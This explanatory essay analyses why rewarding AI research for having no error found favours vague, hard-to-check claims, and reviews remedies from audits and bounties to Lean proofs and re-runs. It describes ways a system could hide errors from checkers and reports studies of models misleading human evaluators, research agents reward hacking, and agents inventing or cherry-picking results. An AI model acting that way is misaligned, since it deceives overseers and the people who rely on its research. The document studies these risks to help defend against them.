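The vague claim is wrong five times as often as the checkable claim but still receives about 6% more reward. The checkable claim would receive more only if checkers found more than 16% of the errors in vague claims.

Halving the probability that checkers detect an error raises the reward as much as halving the error rate does, and it may take only worse documentation rather than better research. Accuracy also affects the reward less as detection gets worse. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 10% adds 0.32 points per claim when checkers find 80% of errors, but only 0.02 when they find 5%.

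Training makes whatever earned more points more common, whether or not the system intends this. As a crude model, suppose that half of a system's claims are vague, and that each round of training changes the share of each kind of claim in proportion to the points it earns. After 20 rounds, 76% of the claims are vague. The error rate has risen from 30% to 40%, but people find errors in 3.8% of claims, down from 5.3%. Anyone who watched only the number of errors found would think that the research had improved.

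If the system can't affect the probability that an error is found, the same reward is useful, because the system can earn more only by making fewer errors.

### How errors become harder to find

A system could lower the detection probability in several ways:

| Change in the research | Why fewer errors surface |
|---|---|
| Vaguer claims | "The method often helps" is compatible with almost any later result |
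| Missing code or data | Outsiders can't rerun the analysis |
| Longer arguments | Checkers run out of time before they reach the false step |
| Topics that few people can judge | The few experts may never read the paper |
| Results that fail late | A forecast for 2035 can't turn out wrong before a reward date in 2027 |

The reward date matters even for claims that people will eventually check. Steen and colleagues estimated that 35% of eventual retractions come within a year. If people found errors in the checkable claim at that pace, they would have found only 28% of them after a year, and the chance of losing the point would be 2.8%, almost as low as for the vague claim.

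A system can also reduce its errors without doing better research, by making fewer claims or keeping to obvious ones.

### Convincing without being correct

No one appears to have tested this reward directly on research. The closest experiments use easier tasks with known answers, so researchers can check whether training reduced the errors or only made them harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. The rewards for answers came from models that predicted which answers people would accept or prefer. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests. They then paid people to judge the outputs,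 allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. People had become worse at recognising wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people did not accept, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
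| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These percentages cover only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so they show that the detection probability itself fell. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were more tangled, so people relied on writing tests instead of reading the code, and some programs passed every test.

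Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate and wrong ones misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. But the models are several years old, and experts with a whole day might have caught many more errors than the study's participants did in a few minutes.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the same to happen when AI systems do research on AI safety. If human approval determines the reward, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimises AI systems for it more strongly. They add that AI systems may make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. For example, an agent might give a file a name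 that lets the model it is testing recognise the test, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Their argument is about future systems, and they did not test it.

### Safer answers that say less

Other experiments use a reward closer to the one in the example, because the model earns it only if a checker finds nothing wrong. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to split each long answer into separate claims and check every one. An answer earned one point if the judge found support for every claim and zero otherwise, with small deductions for thin content and bad formatting.

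For one of their models, Qwen3-4B, multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were right gives these figures per answer:

| Test | Supported claims, before and after | Unsupported claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FactScore | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |

The answers became more accurate but contained only about half as many correct facts, despite the deduction for thin content. On FactScore, the share of answers without an unsupported claim rose from 5% to 44%. But the model also learned to refuse about 30% of the questions, and Wang and colleagues counted refusals among these answers, so refusals probably account for much of the rise. Refusing is better than inventing facts, but a research system that learned the same caution might avoid hard questions it could have answered.

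A model can also make correct statements that don't answer the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, gave no details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues rewarded one version of a model only for the share of its claims that were right, and that share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%. A second AI model, acting as judge, preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of correct facts raised accuracy to 74.5%, but the judge then preferred the new answers only 36.9% of the time, because the extra facts were often irrelevant. When the researchers instead added a reward for relevance, the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time, and accuracy was still 68.1%.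 No human judges confirmed these results.

The improvement may also be hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated training of this kind with less computing power. Accuracy rose by 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points on two tests, about a tenth of the published gains, and the answers became less detailed.

### What research agents do

Reward hacking means getting a good score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 38 research tasks without telling them to reward hack. The models reward hacked in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, but in only 2.9% of attempts at tasks that required a specific working program.

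This fits the idea that weak checking encourages bad work, because a claim in an open-ended task may leave little evidence in the code. But the two groups of tasks differed in other ways too, and the models also had a pass mark to reach. The experiment didn't train them on the result, so it can't show what months of reward for undetected errors would do.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found the opposite behaviour in two case studies, where the agents started with more attractive claims and gave them up for negative results. Reviewers read the agents' code and work records and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented anything. Some collaborators argued that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking. Their concern applies when research is rewarded for having no error found, since "we found no effect" may be a safe claim if few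 people try to overturn negative results.

An AI system could also mislead readers without stating anything false. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) had models describe statistical results, using prompts that pressed them to play the findings up or down. The tone of the reports changed far more than their factual content. Unlike a wrong number, an overenthusiastic summary rarely leads to a correction. This experiment also changed only the prompts and didn't reward the models for avoiding criticism.

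Experiments have shown that training a model on a flawed check can make its errors harder to notice, and that rewarding it for answers without errors can make those answers less detailed or less relevant. It is reasonable to infer that rewarding AI research for having no error found would have the same effects, because research offers more ways to hide an error than a short program does, but nobody knows how large the effects would be.

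### Training models to be checkable

Developers can reward a model for answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions eventually became almost unreadable, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. Errors can therefore become harder to detect even when a model is rewarded for true correctness.

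Their alternative trains two models in turn. A small verifier model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger prover model then writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it gets the highest reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it gets the highest reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The next verifier trains on both kinds of solution, so it learns from the tricks that fooled the previous one.

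Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than the one trained for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax". The flaws in the sneaky solutions also became subtler, and people seemed to get worse at spotting them, although that part of the study had design problems.

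Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers solely to convince the verifier, which is close to a reward for having no error found. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size and had been through only a few rounds, the prover learned to fool it and got fewer than 20% of the problems right. Verifiers ten times larger withstood the same attack after the first round. A reward for passing a check may be safe if the check is strong enough, but the researchers could tell which verifiers were strong enough only because they knew the correct answers.

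Training also requires those answers, to determine which solutions get the helpful reward and which get the sneaky one. Research questions rarely have known answers. Developers could train on solved problems and hope that the model still writes checkable arguments when it does research, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate is another proposal for making errors easier to detect. Two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can judge a single small step. This works only if the honest side can find the wrong step.

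*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent that with an "obfuscated argument", which splits an easy question into parts that are too hard to check. Suppose a standard test shows that a very large number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none between *X* and the number itself. At least one of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors. So the opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't say which statement is false.

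An error can be just as hard to find in a long research argument simply because of the argument's length. If one step out of 200 is false, a checker who reads ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, the same as for the vague claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. To win, the prover must pick a part and show that its probability is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can give many parts low probabilities, and the prover can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average defeat a false claim without much more computation than the prover uses.

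However, the method rejects some correct arguments, because a correct claim is sure to win only if the prover can split it so that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. An earlier preprint defined this stability condition incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake. If a reward for having no known error had come due before they found it, the wrong theorem would have earned the full amount.

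### Penalties that grow as detection falls

Developers can also change the payment rule. With the same two claims, the average pay would be:

| Rule | Checkable claim | Vague claim |
|---|---|---|
| One point if nobody finds an error | 0.92 | 0.975 |
| Penalty divided by the detection probability | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Full audit of 12% of claims | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Full audit of 50% of claims | 0.91 | 0.74 |
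| Credit in proportion to the power of the test passed | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Bounties that raise detection in vague claims to 30% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| No credit for claims that people can't check | 0.92 | 0 |

Under the second rule, every claim earns a point, but the system loses 1/*d* points if someone finds an error, which is 1.25 points for the checkable claim and 20 for the vague one. The average deduction is *pd* × 1/*d* = *p*, so the average score per claim equals the share of claims that are correct. The economist Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to crime in 1968, arguing that if the police catch few offenders, the fine must be larger to deter the rest.

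The rule is exact if developers know *d*, but when *d* is small, misjudging it slightly can change the reward a lot. Suppose developers believe that checkers find 5% of the errors in vague claims, but the true figure is 1%. The average deduction is then 50% × 1% × 20 = 0.10 points, so the vague claim earns 0.90, the same as the checkable one. A system that could tell where developers had overestimated the detection rate would earn the most by working in those areas.

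Luck also has a large effect. In a batch of 100 vague claims, the expected deduction is 50 points, but there is an 8% chance that nobody finds any error and the system loses nothing. False flags do more damage too, since the system loses 20 points when someone mistakenly complains about a correct vague claim. No penalty works if the probability of detecting an error is zero.

### Random full audits

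Random audits give every claim some chance of a thorough check, however few people would otherwise read it. Suppose that auditors examine a share *a* of all claims and catch every error in them. The chance that someone finds an error is then

*p* × (*d* + *a*(1 − *d*))

This is 0.08 + 0.02*a* for the checkable claim and 0.025 + 0.475*a* for the vague one. The two are equal when *a* is about 12%. At that rate, the system has no reason to prefer either claim, so to favor the checkable one, developers would need to audit more than 12% or punish errors found in audits more heavily.

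The 12% figure assumes that audits catch every error. If auditors catch all the errors in checkable claims but only 30% of those in vague ones, they have to audit 45% of claims to remove the advantage. If they catch less than about 16% of the errors in vague claims, even auditing every claim won't remove it. Auditors therefore need the authority to demand code and data and to ask exactly what a claim means. Even then, some papers make too few testable claims to audit.

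Audits also make scaled penalties more reliable, because auditors choose how many claims to examine. If they audit 10% at random and deduct ten points for each error they find, the average deduction is again *p*, or 0.10 for the checkable claim and 0.50 for the vague one. Developers then need to know only how many errors the audits miss, not how often other readers find errors.

### Tests of known power and bounties

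Developers could give credit only when a claim passes a test, and give more credit when the test is more powerful. A test's power is the share of errors it would catch, so a powerful test is what Mayo calls a severe one. If the credit for passing equals the test's power, the checkable claim earns 0.74 on average, because it passes a test with 80% power 92% of the time. The vague claim passes a test with 5% power 97.5% of the time but earns only 0.05 on average.

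This rule also rewards the system for making a vague claim precise. If the precise version is still wrong half the time but can be tested with 80% power, it passes only 60% of the time, yet the system's reward rises from 0.05 to 0.48.

Measuring the power is difficult, because planted errors have to stay secret and resemble the system's own mistakes. It also helps to choose the test before the research begins, so that agents can't pick an easy one afterwards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to correct faults such as deception in other models, and benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether they had succeeded. But a test chosen in advance can still be weak, like the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used to reward programs.

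Bounties pay outsiders for errors they can prove, but a flat bounty would attract checkers to the wrong claims. Suppose a check costs £300 of someone's time. At the rates in the example, it finds an error 8% of the time in a checkable claim and 2.5% of the time in a vague one, so the bounty has to exceed £3,750 for the first and £12,000 for the second to be worth the checker's time. A £5,000 bounty would bring more checkers to claims that people already check well and none to the vague ones. Developers would have to pay more where errors are harder to find.

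Obfuscated arguments also weaken bounties, because someone who knows that a conclusion is wrong earns nothing if they can't show where the error is. Developers would need independent judges to confirm the errors. They would also need a way to prevent collusion, because one AI system could plant easy errors for another to find if the bounty were larger than the reward the first system lost.

### Refusing credit for claims that people can't check

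The simplest remedy is to give no credit for a claim unless others can check it. This gives the system a strong reason to publish its code and state its claims precisely. The rule does little harm when a vague claim could have been made precise.

But the answers to some valuable questions are hard to check, however clearly researchers write. Suppose a correct checkable claim is worth 1, a correct hard-to-check answer is worth 5, and a wrong one of either kind is worth −1. A hundred checkable claims, 90 of them correct, are worth 90 − 10 = 80. A hundred hard-to-check answers, half of them correct, are worth 250 − 50 = 200. A system that earned credit only for checkable claims would produce the less valuable work.

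AI safety research has this problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* dealt with faults that suited automation partly because benchmarks for them already existed. Other questions, such as how to supervise systems on tasks that people can't judge, lacked such benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can't avoid judgements of this kind when they assess whether an AI system is safe. They have to decide what its behaviour in tests implies about its behaviour elsewhere, and how far ten studies that share an assumption support one another. Researchers would still need to make these judgements even if they got no credit for them.

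Developers could instead leave hard-to-check work out of the automatic reward and label its results as unverified. People would then decide whether to fund it and how far to rely on it. This keeps the work going without training a system to exploit weak checks, but the system gets no training signal on some of the questions where its help would be most valuable.

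## Proof checking and re-running as ways to verify research

When people search a paper for errors and find none, the paper may be correct or the search may have been poor. Two kinds of check can give a more definite result, though neither confirms that the whole paper is correct. Mathematicians can write out a proof so that a computer can check every step, and researchers who work with data can rerun an analysis.

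### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that many mathematicians and AI companies use. This short Lean file proves that adding any whole number to itself gives an even number:

```
def IsEven (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

`Nat` stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∃ means "there exists". The file first defines *m* as even if it equals 2 × *k* for some *k*. The statement of the theorem follows, and the last line is the proof. To show that *n* + *n* is even, we need a *k* and a proof that *n* + *n* = 2 × *k*. The last line uses *n* as *k*, along with `Nat.two_mul`, a result from Lean's library that 2 × *n* = *n* + *n*. Adding `.symm` swaps the two sides of that equation.

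The last line is a "proof term". Lean treats a statement as a type, like the types for numbers and text in other programming languages, and treats a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Checking a proof is then like checking that a program never uses text where it needs a number. For harder theorems, people and AI systems usually write commands that search for the steps, and Lean turns the result into a proof term.

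A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the finished proof. An AI model can produce a thousand bad proofs before a good one without doing harm, because the kernel rejects the bad ones. We therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the model. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues had AI agents attempt open problems in Lean because language models are too unreliable to trust without such a check.

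If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file. Barring bugs, the kernel rejects every false step, while a typical BMJ reviewer catches about 30% of major errors.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

The kernel can't tell whether the definitions mean what the paper's readers think they mean. Suppose that someone leaves out "2 *" in the example:

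```
def IsEven (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = k
```

Suppose a definition in Lean mistakenly calls a number even if it equals some number, rather than twice some number. Every number then counts as even, and Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. This mistake is easy to spot in a one-line definition, but a research result can depend on many definitions that build on one another.

Lean's conventions can also change what a formula means. Lean's type for natural numbers, `Nat`, has no negative numbers, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0 instead of an error. A formula copied faithfully from a paper may therefore be true in Lean but false in the paper. Contradictory assumptions are another danger. Lean will accept a proof of almost any claim about "every number above 5 and below 3", because there are no such numbers.

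A well-known AI proof from November 2025 had a problem in the statement it proved. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 on a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Early announcements said that it had solved a problem open for nearly 30 years. But the mathematician Terence Tao explained that the problem had appeared in three papers, two of which left out a key condition. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. Aristotle had proved this easier version within hours, and the harder version was still open.

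Lean correctly accepted the proof, and the formal statement matched the problem as stated in two of the papers. The mistake predated the AI system and had gone unnoticed because nobody had tried hard enough to solve the easy version.

A Lean proof can also contain a gap, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should be, though it gives a warning. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Quartz reported that the files contained no `sorry` and took this as a sign that every step was verified.

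The absence of the word `sorry` from a Lean proof is good evidence but not enough on its own, because someone can also fill a gap by declaring the missing step to be an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a proof assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any others need an explanation. Even a proof with no gaps and no extra axioms might not match the manuscript. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of both the manuscripts and the Lean versions.

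The kernel could have a bug that lets it accept a false proof. Programmers have found and fixed such bugs in several proof assistants. These bugs matter little when a person writes a proof in good faith, because the proof is unlikely to depend on one by accident. An AI system that tries millions of candidates and is rewarded for any that pass is more likely to produce a proof that does. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel greatly reduces this risk.

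The statement and its definitions are therefore the main things left to check, and they are usually far shorter than the proof. One way to test a definition is to prove simple facts about it. With the faulty definition of "even", nobody could prove that 3 is not even. It also helps if a person writes the formal statement before the AI system starts looking for a proof, so the system can't make its task easier by changing the statement.

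### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and only some of them have Lean proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI calls them "raw research data" and says that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

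About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a Lean proof and 216 don't. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. That is somewhat less than the 58% without Lean proofs, perhaps because OpenAI counted some results as verified by other means.

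Errors surfaced within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

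Lean catches mistakes such as a wrong sign in a proof. It may not catch a mistake in a printed statement or hypothesis, because the formal version can include a condition that the manuscript leaves out.

Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 (2.4%) were withdrawn or revised, but this is a poor estimate of how many are wrong, because hardly anyone could have read them all in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

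Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the risk of false proofs. If the model wrote convincing but wrong proofs for only 1% of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI included all of them in the release, 40 of the 372 results would be wrong, which is more than a tenth. Lean would reject the wrong proofs, so all 40 would be among the roughly 216 results without a Lean proof, and nearly a fifth of those would be wrong.

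Human reviewers may struggle to find the errors. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University as saying he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. If a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians can trust it without following the argument, as long as they understand the statement. An unreadable argument without a Lean proof has passed no check. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review.

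Asking another AI model doesn't settle the matter either. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that ChatGPT called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". That is a reason to look for a mistake, but someone still has to find one. Castillo-Ramirez writes that when his own AI checks found nothing wrong, this was far from having a Lean proof.

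### Three questions for a re-run

Outside mathematics, most papers rest on data, and verifying them usually starts with running the analysis again. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points. Someone who re-runs the authors' code on the same data may also get 5 points. But the code might leave out all patients over 70, although the paper says that it includes everyone. Even if the code does exactly what the paper says, the effect might shrink to 1 point under an equally reasonable analysis that adjusts for patients' age. "Reproducible" can refer to any of three different checks:

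| Question | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same data and code give the same numbers? | The code produces the printed numbers | Bugs, poor methods, false data |
| Does the code do what the paper says? | The paper describes the analysis accurately | Poor methods, false data |
| Does the conclusion hold under other reasonable analyses? | It doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice | False data, or a flaw that all the analyses share |

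All three are reanalyses of the original data, so they can easily miss invented data.

### Getting the same numbers

Machine-learning experiments should be easy to re-run because they happen on computers. In July 2026, the company SAI Labs published an audit of all 168 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had chosen for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions. AI agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) gives the fullest account of the audit.

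Only 104 of the papers had public code. 程 (2026) reports in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that 92 papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in eight.

Press accounts differ on the details. 机器之心 gives the 34 and the 8 as shares of 105 completed re-runs instead of 92 papers, and Qazinform describes the lower threshold as "more than two" claims instead of more than 40%. The two thresholds are the same for a paper with five claims, but for a paper with twenty, more than 40% means more than eight. The 40% figure is probably right, since 程 and 机器之心 agree on it.

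程 also describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, which is an overstatement. The agents may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in those papers. Many of the failed attempts gave no result, rather than a different one, because some code wouldn't run, some files were missing, and four papers relied on models that were no longer available.

In the median paper, the agents reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims, depending on the minimum number of testable claims required to include a paper. When SAI left out experiments that didn't run, stopped early or needed more powerful hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. These problems explain part of the poor result, but in a typical paper the results still didn't match at least half of the remaining claims.

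A mismatch doesn't prove that the paper is wrong. Training a model usually involves random choices, so results vary between runs, and an agent can choose the wrong settings when the instructions are incomplete. To find out how many mismatches were the authors' fault, experts would have to examine a random sample of them. SAI, co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, reviews research as a business, so it benefits commercially if ordinary peer review looks inadequate.

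A larger effort on the same conference shows how much the results can depend on who does the re-running. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people used AI coding agents over 19 days to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. In all, 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. If only one team had tried any of these papers, its verdict would have looked more certain than it was.

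Participants chose the papers themselves, so these percentages may not apply to the whole conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 participants only $20 each in computing credit, but SAI estimated that fully re-running one of the oral papers would typically cost about $8,900. Many participants must therefore have tested smaller versions of the experiments, which can fail even when the original claim is true.

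*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce 30 AI studies, in which the researchers met 20 kinds of problem. It also mentions a project that tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded for only 25% of them.

### Checking the code against the paper

Re-running a study's code can reproduce its published numbers even when the code is wrong. The best evidence comes from the Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to re-examine published studies. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) checked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the papers reproduced fully, yet about 25% had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages.

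If both figures apply to the same papers, at least 10% of the papers had a coding error and still gave the published numbers, even if every paper that failed to reproduce fully (fewer than 15%) also had one. A bug gives the same wrong answer each time the code runs, so someone who only compares the output with the printed table won't notice it.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an AI tool called AuditOwl to look for such problems by comparing papers with their code. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* describes its use on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from the NeurIPS conference, 87 of which had code that the tool could retrieve. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. It could find the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8% of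 the papers.

Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of the reports and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. The tool's precision therefore seems high, but its recall is unknown. Most of the reports were about missing code or differences between the paper and the code. Missing code prevents a check but doesn't show that a result is wrong.

Two of SAI's examples are more troubling. One paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of scores from an AI judge, but the published code contained neither the judge nor any program that could produce the table.

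Even code that matches the paper may not show everything the researchers did. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested two AI systems that carry out whole research projects. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that both systems invented results when experiments went badly, and also ran experiments several times and reported only the best outcome. If the published code repeats only that run, it will give the printed number, and readers won't learn about the other runs. Shah's team therefore wants such systems to keep logs of everything they tried.

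### Trying other reasonable analyses

Researchers have to make many choices that their data don't determine, such as which outliers to drop. Brodeur and colleagues ran more than 5,000 re-analyses of the 110 papers, changing such choices. About 70% of the re-analyses supported the original result and about 30% did not, even though the papers came from journals that already require authors to share data and code.

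Гоменюк describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to reproduce a published astronomical distance scale of about 2.70 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The researchers fixed 12 versions of the analysis in advance, which differed in how they selected stars, which parts of the sky they left out and how they corrected the distance measurements. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one version matched the paper.

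The correction that explained the difference was in the original paper, but the agents didn't see why it mattered until they had run the analyses. The mismatches therefore weren't evidence against the published value. A match alone wouldn't be strong evidence for it either, because one of 12 versions spread over such a wide range could come close to 2.70 by chance. Someone has to explain why one set of choices is better than the others. The researchers tried the same approach on 13 Nature papers and found that 11 didn't specify the analysis clearly enough to identify a single set of steps.

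Research can also be bad even if every experiment runs. In two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues gave each AI agent six days and $3,000 for AI use to answer a research question from an unpublished paper. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The agents settled for negative results, which the original papers' authors reviewed as they would for a conference. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both rejections.

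The reviewers criticised the experimental design, the unsupported conclusions and the unclear writing. One of them, David Africa, thought the agents had chosen their methods after seeing the results. Re-running the agents' code would not fix any of this, because the code could give the same numbers every time and the conclusions would still not follow from them.

Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's reviews of its own drafts never recommended acceptance, but they mostly returned "weak reject" where the experts rejected the paper outright. The agents also consulted outside AI reviewing tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which recommended accepting early drafts. Two papers are too few to measure how often AI research fails. The experts also had their own answers to the same questions, which made them well informed but perhaps less open to a different approach.

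### Cost, coverage and the errors that remain

Formal proof covers a narrow range of research but leaves few kinds of error. Re-running covers much more, at widely varying cost:

| Check | Cost | Works for | Main errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Weeks per paper by hand, perhaps hours with AI | Mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science | Wrong statement or definitions |
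| Same data and code | About $8,900 for a typical ICML oral paper, but little for many small datasets | Studies with shared data and code | Bugs, poor methods, false data |
| Code compared with paper | Expert time or an AI tool | Studies with shared code | Poor methods, false data |
| Other reasonable analyses | Expert time to choose them | Studies with shared data | False data, shared flaws |

Castillo-Ramirez estimates that certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks, while he can often check one specific objection in a few minutes, so he thinks most papers don't need a full formal proof. AI systems may change this. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took 17 hours to formalise and verify its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion. But however quickly the model works, experts still have to spend time checking that the formal statement is the right one.

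The cost of re-running a study depends mainly on how much computing it needs. SAI estimates that 17 of the 105 ICML papers would cost more than $100,000 each to re-run fully, and that one would cost nearly $2.2 million. Judging the outcome also takes time. *PaperBench*, a test of whether AI systems can replicate machine-learning papers, found that grading a single attempt can take an expert tens of hours. *PaperBench* introduced an AI judge to save time, but the judge made mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.83 against expert verdicts.

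Many papers need both proof checking and re-running. According to 程, 54% of the mistakes reported in Bianchi and colleagues' audit of machine-learning papers were in mathematics or formulas. Re-running the experiments wouldn't reveal a false theorem, and a Lean proof of the theorem wouldn't show that the experiments worked. Passing one check should therefore count as evidence only for the part of the paper it covers.

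Coverage also depends on what authors share. SAI could not find code for 64 of the 168 oral papers, so those papers couldn't fail a re-run. If a list shows only failures, authors who share nothing look better than authors who share buggy code, which adds to the incentive to make claims that nobody can check. A fairer list would have separate labels for "reproduced", "ran but did not match", "would not run" and "nothing to run".

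In laboratory science, re-running the analysis checks only the last part of the work. It can show that a chemist's spreadsheet gives the printed average, but not that the samples were pure or the instrument was working. To check those, someone has to repeat the measurement. According to the New York Times (2026), the geochemist Clair Patterson announced in 1953 that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old, over a billion years older than earlier estimates. He later said that some of the best critics in the world had tried to destroy his number, without success.

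Neither proof checking nor re-running can verify most work based on interviews, historical interpretation or observations of events that happened once. A historian's argument about why a government fell has no code to run and can't be derived from axioms. Other historians can check whether the quotations are accurate and whether the archives contain evidence against the argument, but they may still reasonably disagree about the conclusion. An anthropologist's account of a village that has since changed can be even harder to check, because the only record may be the anthropologist's own notes.
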